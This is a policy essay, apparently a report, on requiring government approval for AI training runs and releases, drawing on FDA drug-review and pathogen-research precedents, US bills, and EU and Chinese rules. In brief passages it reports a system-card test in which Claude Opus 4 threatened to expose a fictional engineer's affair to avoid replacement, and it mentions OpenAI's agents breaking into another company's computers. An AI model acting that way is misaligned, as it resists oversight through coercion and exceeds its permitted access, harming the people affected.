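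*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals clustered in the weeks before the FDA's review deadlines. The FDA or the manufacturer was also more likely to withdraw a drug for safety reasons if it had been approved in the last two months before a deadline (odds ratio 5.5, 95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8). If 2% of other drugs were withdrawn, this would mean withdrawal of about 10% of drugs approved in those two months, with a range of about 3% to 36% across the confidence interval.

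FDA staff disputed some of the data. The pattern could also arise because difficult drugs take longer to review and so reach the deadline more often, but drugs approved after the deadline would then be expected to do badly too. Carpenter and other colleagues reported a similar pattern in a larger study in 2012. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) found that regulators in several countries approve more drugs in December and before national holidays, and that those drugs have more reported side effects. The size of the effect is uncertain, but it would be surprising if deadlines did not affect AI reviewers too.

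A drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it, even if the agency misses its deadline. This rule doesn't remove the pressure to approve, at least when an agency's funding and reputation depend on meeting its targets. A reviewer of AI training runs could reduce that pressure by reporting how many reviews it completed on time, without counting approvals as successes.

### What happens if the deadline passes

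Under a 1938 law, the United States approved new drugs by default, with an application taking effect after 60 days unless the FDA objected. In 1960 and 1961 the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the US market by repeatedly finding its application incomplete, which restarted the clock. The drug caused severe birth defects abroad. In 1962 Congress replaced the rule with a requirement that the FDA actively approve each new drug. Kelsey's case is alarming because the outcome depended on one stubborn reviewer. Under default approval, a company can also benefit from sending an understaffed office more material than it can review in time.

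Default refusal protects the public when a reviewer is overloaded, but applicants must wait until the reviewer acts. The 2026 pathogen policy works this way in practice. An agency can fund borderline research only after the review body makes a recommendation, and nothing happens automatically if the review runs past 90 days.

The FDA now uses both rules. A company can start testing a new drug on people 30 days after filing its plan unless the agency objects, but it can't sell the drug without a positive decision. A similar arrangement would suit AI. A developer could begin small trial runs if the reviewer didn't object within, say, 14 days, while the large run and each later stage would need written approval. If the reviewer missed a deadline on the large run, it could extend the review once, for a fixed period and with written reasons. An unresolved case would then go to a named senior official,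 who would have to decide and would be accountable for the delay. The run still couldn't start without approval.

### Expedited review and its abuse

The US government limits the 30-day pathogen review to research that responds directly to a declared health or agricultural emergency, or is critical to national security. The head of the funding agency or a representative must request it after consulting the president's science and national security advisers. The potential benefits must also exceed the potential risks, which is an odd condition because weighing the two is a large part of the review's purpose. A reviewer who receives such a request therefore knows that senior officials have already made that judgment.

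Exceptions can also become routine. Ten of the 21 projects in the 2014 pause received exemptions as "urgently necessary", and 36 of the 55 new drugs that the FDA's main drug centre approved in 2023 had used at least one expedited programme. This doesn't prove abuse, since many of those drugs treated serious diseases. But an AI developer would easily pass a "critical to national security" test as long as the government saw itself in a race with China.

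Reviewers can work faster without dropping checks. US ethics boards moved urgent Covid-19 studies to the front of the queue, held extra meetings and set up special panels, according to *A snapshot of U.S. IRB review of COVID-19 research*. The Kenyan reviewers cut the wait for first comments from about two months to 19 days. A reviewer of AI training runs could speed up urgent reviews with spare staff, and charge the developer for them. It could also limit each developer to one expedited review a year. A developer that used it on a routine upgrade would then have to wait in the ordinary queue if an emergency came up later that year.

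## What the public is told about approval decisions

Outsiders could not tell whether developers were abusing expedited review unless someone published how often developers requested it. HHS never regularly published such figures for P3CO, and the White House appears to have published none for its reviews of AI models.

### What HHS disclosed about pathogen reviews

HHS did not announce that it had cleared the two bird flu projects. Most people found out in February 2019, when *Science* reported it. HHS told the magazine that it couldn't release the reviews because they contained proprietary information and details of a grant competition. Later that month Lipsitch and Inglesby complained in the *Washington Post* that nobody outside the government could judge how rigorous the process had been.

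ASPR's website now describes all four projects that reached the department, so the refusals are not completely secret. But the descriptions are short and don't explain how the group applied each of its eight criteria, and the subject of the 2024 project is still unknown. Readers can't work out from what is published which official account of the 2019 case is right.

In its 2023 audit, GAO recommended that HHS disclose who was in the group and how the group applied the criteria. The second disclosure matters more, because a reader who knows that a virologist was in the group still doesn't know why the group thought there was no safer method. In March 2025 HHS officials said they were still working on the recommendation, and at the end of that year they had not carried it out.

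In January 2026 GAO made a broader complaint, about all the pathogen research that HHS funds or conducts. It recommended that HHS regularly publish the outcomes of its risk reviews, the steps taken to reduce risk and the total number of higher-risk projects. HHS agencies already compile much of this information. In December 2024 they sent the president's homeland security adviser a report on the risks they had found in dual-use projects and the safety measures for each.

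FDA officials told GAO they had not already published this information because nobody required them to. ASPR and CDC officials favoured releasing general information, such as how many proposals their agencies had turned down because of risk, though the CDC officials wanted to take care with private, proprietary and security-related details. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendation, but promised to be open about the scope of the research and safety measures once the new pathogen policy was in place.

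Such figures are hard to call dangerous, because the government already publishes similar ones. The Federal Select Agent Program's annual report gives the number of restricted experiments the program reviewed, approved and denied. Since June 2025, NIH has also expected institutions to post their biosafety committees' minutes, which record the reasons for decisions. If a university can publish its reasoning about a risky experiment, a federal department could probably publish some of its own.

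### The annual report under the 2026 policy

The new independent review body must publish an annual report on its recommendations. The US government allows it to leave out confidential business information, sensitive details about identifiable people, legitimate intellectual property, and information that might compromise national security or the safety and security of research. Each exception is reasonable, but a proposal to alter a virus could fall under nearly all of them. The policy also doesn't assign anyone outside government to check how the body uses the exceptions.

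The policy also doesn't list what the report must contain. A single sentence giving the number of recommendations for and against funding might be enough to comply. The report covers only recommendations, while the funding agencies make the decisions. If an agency funded a project against the body's advice, nobody would have to tell the public. The agencies also write annual reports, which include what institutions have told them about privately funded work, but these go to the president's science adviser, national security adviser and budget director.

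Two small changes to the report would help a lot. It could show each recommendation beside the agency's decision and state how many entries the body had shortened or removed under each exception.

### The AI framework that only companies have read

The federal framework for reviewing AI models is more secret than P3CO was. HHS at least published its criteria, but the White House has shared its rules only with participating companies. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among them. The June executive order doesn't require publication, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that smaller and open-source developers were generally left out of the discussions.

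The fullest statement of the government's reasons comes from the freedom-of-information lawsuit over the framework. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) explains that the nonprofit sued on September 1 to obtain the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the reviews. On October 30 the government answered that it had found 30 relevant records, 60 pages in all, and would release none of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a summary of the government's letter:

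| Records | Pages | Main reasons for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31 | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; internal deliberations and legal advice |
| A draft executive order from May, cited as the record on legal authority | 7 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming the "trusted partners" cleared for early access | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential customer lists |

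The customer lists are a good reason for secrecy, since a company's rivals would want to see them. The case for withholding the whole framework is weaker. The government says it can't separate out any part for release, but a seven-page framework presumably contains some deadlines and procedures that seem unlikely to help an attacker. No court appears to have ruled on the question.

Officials have also cut back on publishing test results. Days after the June order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop issuing public reports on the models it assessed (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* links that instruction to growing concern that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. That concern is valid for detailed results, but it doesn't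 explain why the public can't know which kinds of ability lead to a review.

In *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), twenty-eight groups, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, asked President Trump to publish the White House AI framework. They accept that he may need to withhold some parts. They argue mainly that rules known only to the largest companies give those companies an advantage, and that Congress can't write a good law on frontier AI without seeing how the current system works.

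De Mooy cites US export controls on encryption as a useful precedent. For decades, the government published limits on key length, so a company could work out whether it needed a licence, but kept its own methods of assessment classified. De Mooy would similarly publish the kinds of capability that bring a model under review and keep the tests secret. She would also publish yearly figures on the number, length and results of reviews, and announce promptly when a review leads to a restriction.

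### What developers have to publish

State and European laws require more openness from the companies than the White House has shown about its own reviews.

| Rule | What the public gets | What only officials get |
|---|---|---|
| California's 2025 law | Large developers' safety frameworks; a report with each new frontier model, including summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators | Reports of serious incidents; summaries of the risks from internal use |
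| New York's RAISE Act, as signed | Information about safety protocols; annual reports from a new state office | Incident reports within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and code | A summary of the training data; shortened versions of the framework and Model Report, where needed to assess or reduce serious risks | The full framework and Model Report |

California lets companies remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it. They must also keep the full version for five years. An official can therefore compare the two versions later, which makes it riskier for a company to hide an embarrassing test result by claiming secrecy.

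California's law requires the report only for models above a compute threshold, so the law may not have required Anthropic to publish one for most of the company's 2026 models.

Companies mostly publish their test results in system cards, documents released with a model that describe its abilities, known problems and safeguards. A card may also give the risk level the company assigned and the results of outside testing. System cards can be frank. Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Opus 4, which is about 120 pages long, describes a test in which the model threatened to reveal a fictional engineer's affair to avoid being replaced.

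But each company chooses what to include in its reports and model cards. OpenAI left the model's size, training compute and data out of its 2023 report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. Outsiders overestimated Anthropic's training compute despite its published cards, until Kaplan corrected them. Whether and when a card is published also varies. In 2025 Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before publishing its model card, and OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model.

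### Why a safety document is not a decision

Even a perfect system card would give only the developer's account. To judge a reviewer, the public needs to know who decided, what standard they used, what they allowed, on what conditions and why. The California, New York and EU rules don't produce this information about training runs, because none of them requires an official to approve a run. The EU comes closest to publishing an official judgement, since the AI Act requires the Commission to keep a public list of models it considers to pose systemic risk.

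The US government made decisions about finished models in June 2026. Most of what the public knows about those decisions comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and journalists' sources, so outsiders can't check whether officials had better reasons than the ones Anthropic described.

Drug regulation shows that applicants are an unreliable source of information about refusals. Lurie and colleagues at the FDA (2015) compared 61 letters in which the agency declined to approve a drug with the companies' announcements. In 11 cases the company issued no press release, and in another 13 the press release gave none of the FDA's reasons. Overall, the announcements matched only 14% of the statements in the letters. The FDA began publishing these letters in bulk in 2025. An AI company whose training run was refused would have similar reasons to say nothing or to describe the refusal as a change of plan.

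### What publication could put at risk

Publishing the details of a decision can create an information hazard, the risk that true information will help someone do harm. A detailed refusal of a virus experiment could reveal a mutation that experts expect to work, and a detailed review of an AI model could reveal how to get past its safeguards.

Trade secrets are a bigger problem in AI than in virology. Academic virologists usually want to publish their methods eventually, though they don't want a rival to see a grant proposal first. A frontier developer may never want to publish, and a one-line description of a new training method could be very valuable to competitors.

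Fear of harassment could deter good scientists from joining a panel. But secrecy did not fully protect HHS staff, who received threats while HHS was keeping the review group's membership secret. The secrecy may even have encouraged people to guess who was responsible, though there is no evidence either way.

### What to publish, and when

These risks don't apply equally to everything in a review, so a reviewer could release some information immediately and hold other parts back.

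| Item | What an outsider could check | Danger for pathogens | Danger for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Whether a project should have gone to review | Applicants word proposals to avoid review | Developers stay just under a threshold |
| Reviewers' names | Expertise and conflicts of interest | Threats | Threats; pressure from companies; spying |
| Counts of cases | How often reviewers refuse, and how long they take | Very little | Very little |
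| Outcomes | Whether similar projects get similar treatment | A refusal draws attention to an experiment | Rivals learn of a planned run |
| Short reasons | Whether reviewers applied the rules | Hints about which changes work | Hints about weak safeguards |
| Full files after a delay | Whether the evidence supported the decision | Methods that remain dangerous | Attack methods that still work |

The reviewer should publish its rules before the first case, though test questions can stay secret. Some applicants will adjust their plans to stay outside the rules, but if only the largest companies have read them, those companies can already do this.

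The review body should normally publish its members' names and any financial ties they have. If a member faces a credible threat, it could publish only that person's field and have an inspector general check for conflicts of interest. It could publish the vote total without revealing how each member voted.

Counts of decisions are the easiest items to publish, and they are informative. If a reviewer of AI training runs approved all 36 runs in a year, and we treat those runs as a sample, the long-run refusal rate is probably below about 8%. A low refusal rate wouldn't prove the reviews were too lenient, because developers might have changed or withdrawn their worst plans. The reviewer should therefore count amendments and withdrawals as well. P3CO's record omits those made before a project reached the department.

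**Outcomes.** NIH already publishes titles and summaries of the projects it funds, so naming an approved virus experiment adds little danger. For a refusal, a general description such as "transmissibility of a flu virus" would usually be enough. A reviewer of AI training runs could name the developer and the approved stage once the run had started, when rivals would have less to gain from the news.

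A public notice could explain a decision in two or three sentences. For a virus project, it might read, "Refused. A weakened strain would answer the same question at lower risk." Other scientists could check that reasoning even though the notice doesn't name a mutation. For the invented training run, the notice at the first checkpoint might read, "Halted. The model did better on break-in tests than forecast, and the developer must improve its security." Publishing this on the day of the decision would show thieves that a valuable model was poorly protected, so the reviewer could wait until the company had fixed the problem, with a limit of perhaps 90 days. Security researchers often give software companies about that long to repair a flaw before publishing it.

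Delaying publication of the full files works better for AI than for pathogens, because training methods quickly lose their commercial value. At the sixfold yearly improvement that Ho and colleagues estimated, a developer using the newest methods after three years would need less than 0.5% of the original compute, so few rivals would want the old methods. The reviewer would still have to remove instructions for attacks that worked on current systems. A method for making a virus more transmissible doesn't go out of date as training methods do, and it may become easier to follow as laboratory tools improve. Congress and independent auditors should be able to read the complete pathogen files, but the public version might need to leave out some methods permanently.

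## Proposals to require government approval before training or release

No US law clearly gives officials the power to refuse a training run. Several proposals would create that power. No government has tried requiring approval for training runs, so the proposals rest on argument rather than experience. Most include little detail about what a company could do if the regulator made a mistake.

### The main designs

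The usual starting point is *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and 23 co-authors. They proposed safety standards for frontier developers, registration and reporting so that regulators know what companies are doing, and some way of making companies comply. Their strongest option for ensuring compliance was licensing. A developer would have to show that it had met the standards to get a licence to deploy a new frontier model widely, much as a drug company needs approval to sell a drug. They added that a deployment licence might not be enough, because a model can do harm before release, and that a development licence could complement it. They thought licensing the models of 2023 might be excessive.

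Belfield proposes that a regulator approve each large training run. After notice and a risk assessment, the regulator would allow the run only if satisfied that the risks were low enough. The government would halt runs that broke the rules, such as those it had not been notified about, and could punish the data centre as well as the developer. Belfield would also require approval before release, when the regulator could ask for more tests, safeguards or post-training.

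Requiring approval only at release is simpler, because there is a finished model to test. The closest US proposal is a bill that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating in September 2026. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and that the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks.

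A licence can also cover the whole company. In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body that would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, provided they maintained programmes for testing, risk management and incident reporting. Revoking a licence would close a company's entire frontier business. A regulator is unlikely to do that over one bad plan, so it would also need smaller penalties.

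| Design | Trigger | Decision standard | Who must prove the case | Sanction | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence to deploy, perhaps also to develop (Anderljung and colleagues) | A model that might have dangerous capabilities | The developer met the safety standards | Developer | Fines; loss of the licence | Not worked out |
| Approval of each run (Belfield) | Training compute, at first 10^26 FLOP | The risks are low enough | Developer | Halted run; penalties; loss of access to chips | None described |
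| Power to block release (Senate draft) | The most advanced capabilities | The model is unsafe | Probably the government | No release | Federal court |
| Licence for the company (Blumenthal and Hawley) | Building sophisticated general-purpose models | The company keeps up its safety programmes | Company | Loss of the licence | Not specified |

The burden of proof could matter more than anything else in the table, because forecasts are so uncertain. Suppose a law required extra security for any model that would succeed at more than 30% of break-in tasks. The invented run in the staged review had a forecast of 26%, with a range of 15 to 40%, so neither the developer nor the government could show which side of 30% the model would fall on. The run would have to wait for better security if the burden were on the developer, but could start if it were on the government.

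De Mooy makes the most detailed suggestions on procedure, though they apply to reviews of finished models. Officials would choose from a fixed list of outcomes, from full release to a restriction under a named law, and give written reasons. The developer could appeal to a different authority, and could release the model if officials missed the deadline. That default is reasonable for a service the developer can withdraw later, but it would be a mistake for published weights or the start of a dangerous run, for the same reason as under the 1938 drug law.

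### Bills before Congress in 2026

None of the main bills appears to require approval before training. The best known is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a June 2 discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), published by Trahan's office, the draft would require large frontier developers to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside audits. Developers that didn't comply would face fines and court injunctions, so a court might stop a training run, but only after the developer had broken a rule.

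The draft could also prevent states from requiring approval for training runs. Roll Call (2026) reported that the draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on their use or deployment. States could presumably still require approval before release during that time.

In July Obernolte and Trahan followed it with the FRONTIER Act, under which the government would license private auditors, called independent verification organisations, to assess developers. The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists what the Commerce Department's rules would have to cover, including auditors' conflicts of interest and the grounds for revoking an auditor's licence. It also criticises the bill for creating the official in charge only through one line in its definitions. Another post, *Congress moves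 at tech pace*, notes that developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, down from 15 days in the June draft.

The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation per day, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. For the hypothetical developer paying $4.8 million a day for chips, one continuing violation at that rate would add about a fifth to that cost. The commerce secretary could also order a suspension or restriction when there is an imminent catastrophic risk. That might stop a run already under way, but developers would not need permission to start one. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill overrides state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

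| Proposal | Power over developers | Approval required? |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Audits, fines and injunctions | No |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Licensed auditors, fines and emergency orders | No |
| "Kill switch" bill (July) | Shutdown orders in certain emergencies | No |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft (September) | Power to block a release | Not for training; perhaps in effect for release |
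| Disclosure measure (September) | Disclosure rules | No |
| Sanders bill (September) | Ban on superintelligence; a new department to police the industry | A ban instead |

The bipartisan "kill switch" bill would give the Department of Homeland Security the shutdown power, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission would enforce the disclosure measure, according to Gold's *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (2026). The Sanders bill would ban superintelligence permanently, according to Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

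Two older bills focus more on review before deployment. One in the U.S. Congress would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, certain chips and cloud computing. The other, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would bar developers from deploying an advanced model unless they took part in an Energy Department testing programme, a much weaker condition than passing the tests.

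The Senate draft comes closest to requiring approval, but by mid-September its sponsors had not published the text and were still arguing over who would run the safety tests. In a September 16 letter, a coalition including ARI (2026) asked senators for binding standards set by the government and mandatory independent evaluation before both internal and external deployment. The coalition did not ask for approval of training runs either.

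### What the November elections changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3 (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*) and take control in January. They plan bills that would require independent tests of advanced models and clarify when companies are liable for harm, according to a Reuters story in Claims Journal, *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). Trahan wants outside experts to evaluate leading models against safety standards. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan, campaigned for an independent AI agency with power to police developers. Nobody in the Reuters story proposes that such an agency approve training runs, though it might one day do so.

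President Trump has repeatedly rejected mandatory rules and can veto them. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, reports an early count of 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats for Democrats, with ten House seats and one Senate seat not yet assigned. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Even if all Democrats agreed, they would need the votes of 24 to 34 House Republicans and 11 or 12 Republican senators.

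Democrats could also attach AI rules to a bill that Congress has to pass every year. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, thinks legislation is much more likely than people expect, especially after a crisis. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) thinks the threat of a veto favours light rules.

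It is more certain that committee chairs will be able to demand documents and make executives testify. WilmerHale expects the chairs to ask how companies test models before release. The documents and testimony could fill some gaps in the public record of the government's reviews, but hearings cannot stop a training run.

### What regulators in Europe and China can do

The European Commission already has some of the powers that US bills propose. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model and test the model. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

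These powers let the Commission intervene, but developers don't have to wait for its permission. The AI Act also generally excludes research and development before a model goes on the market, although the duty to notify the Commission can apply before then.

China comes closer to requiring approval, though only for release. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to complete a security assessment and file with the internet regulator before offering the public a service that could influence public opinion. In practice, officials test the service and the company waits for their decision. A technical document from 2024 called for at least 2,000 test questions. A model had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of acceptable ones.

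By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed China's review process, which shows that a government can review many models. But the review mainly covers what a chatbot says, including about politics, and the rules exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public. A dangerous model could therefore pass if its answers were acceptable, or avoid review entirely if the company only used it internally.

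Few countries could soon enforce a stricter approval requirement. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a review of 24 countries led by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) for the World Internet Conference, a body based in China, found that fewer than 30% of them (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reducing risks and controlling deployment. The review recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment when the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, and setting the thresholds in advance.

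### Objections to approval, and replies

When Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, critics suspected that he wanted to keep smaller competitors out. Belfield expects approval to affect only a few companies, once or twice a year each, and to add little to their costs. This is true only while the threshold stays near the frontier. A $5 million application would add less than 4% to the cost of a $140 million run, but it would more than double the cost of a $4 million run, which might produce the same capability two years later. The government could charge lower fees for smaller runs, but preparing an application would still be harder for a small team.

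Requiring approval could also delay models that people need. Network defenders use frontier models to find software flaws, and they lost one when Mythos 5 was withdrawn in June. A regulator can let defenders use a finished model first, but a delay before training holds everyone back, including researchers who might use the model to find medicines. If a new model led to treatments that saved 10,000 lives a year, a 90-day wait would mean about 2,500 more deaths. The wait would still be worthwhile if it made a disaster that would kill ten million people less likely by more than about 0.025 percentage points. Supporters and opponents could agree on that calculation and still disagree about approval, because nobody can measure such a small change in risk.

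Companies might also move their training abroad. To counter this, Belfield proposes barring countries without a certified system of regulation from importing the most advanced chips. Belfield warns that the whole plan becomes much less attractive if algorithms improve significantly, which they have. The United States could instead require approval for any model sold to Americans, wherever the company trained it, as it does for medicines. That would give it power over foreign companies with American customers, but not over weights that anyone can download. A strict rule for American developers might push users towards Chinese open-weight models.

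Regulators also know less about AI than the companies do. Putting the burden of proof on the developer helps, but officials must still be able to recognise a bad argument, and to do so quickly. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) supports approval but raises the concern that normal administrative procedure is too slow for the pace of AI.

The objection about political misuse is harder to answer. Published thresholds, written reasons and a right of appeal would make favouritism easier to prove, but after *Trump v. Slaughter* they would not stop a president from replacing the regulator's leaders. Misuse might also be less visible before training than after release, because customers noticed at once when Fable 5 disappeared but would not notice the absence of a model that was never trained. This is a good reason to let courts review refusals and to publish them after a delay.

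### Limits under US law

An approval law would probably face a free-speech challenge. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment likely protects the algorithms used to build a model but not its weights. In the closest precedent, from the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule requiring a government licence to export his encryption program. A district court held that code could be protected speech. The appeals court distinguished source code, which programmers read, from object code, which only instructs a machine. Weights look more like object code, since people can't read ideas in a trillion numbers. But the appeals court later withdrew its opinion, so the question is still open.

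If a court did treat a model as speech, requiring approval would be a prior restraint, meaning a government restriction on speech before it occurs. Mark and Scher distinguish direct bans on publishing information from administrative restraints. A direct ban is presumed unconstitutional, and the government must show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to justify it. Mark and Scher think a ban on publishing AI research would face this test. Requiring approval to release a model would more likely count as an administrative restraint, which courts allow if the procedure is fair.

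In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide within a short, fixed time, go to court to keep a film off the screen, and prove their case there. If courts applied the same rules to AI, Congress could not simply make developers prove that a model was safe, or let a review run without a deadline. Belfield's design would then need major changes, while the Senate draft's power to block a release would fit the rules better.

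The government would probably have a stronger case for controlling training than release, because running a data centre looks more like industrial activity than speech. A developer could reply that training is a necessary step towards publishing. Restrictions on the means of publishing can also violate the First Amendment. In 1983, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink that fell mainly on a few large newspapers.

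Congress would also have to grant the power explicitly, because under the "major questions" doctrine courts expect clear authorization before an agency makes decisions of great economic and political importance. An agency that tried to require approval for training runs under an old export law would probably lose in court. Congress could solve this by stating that the agency may refuse a run and how it may update the threshold.

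Mark and Scher expect few problems with due process, the right to fair treatment before the government takes something away. They advise regulators to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. Under staged review, a developer that had passed the first checkpoint might claim a right to finish the run and ask for a full hearing before anyone stopped it. The law should therefore limit each approval to one stage.

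### Private certification in return for legal protection

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes an alternative to government approval. The government would authorise and oversee several private bodies, each of which could certify developers that met a higher standard of care. Participation would be voluntary, and certified developers would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for damages) when customers misused their models.

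Ball wants the private bodies to compete, so that they try out different technical standards and ways of checking compliance. He would certify companies instead of models because developers change their models almost every week, and because compute thresholds did not cover the first reasoning models. Private bodies could also adapt faster than a central regulator. A president might find it harder to control several of them than a single agency, though the government would still decide which ones could operate.

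Competition could also lead certifiers to lower their standards, a risk shared by auditors whose clients pay them, though Ball includes safeguards against this. The legal protection might make a developer less careful about misuse. But a company could presumably still be sued if its own agents broke into another company's computers, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, because no customer would have misused the model.

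Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a draft House bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. If it passed, the scheme would be stronger because its protection from some of those claims would be more valuable to developers.

A voluntary certifier could not demand much delay. Suppose a developer sees a 1% chance each year of losing a $10 billion lawsuit over misuse. It should be willing to pay up to about $100 million a year for protection, which would cover very thorough audits. But leaving 100,000 chips idle for 90 days would cost it $432 million, so if a certifier required that, the developer would do better to give up its certificate and start training.
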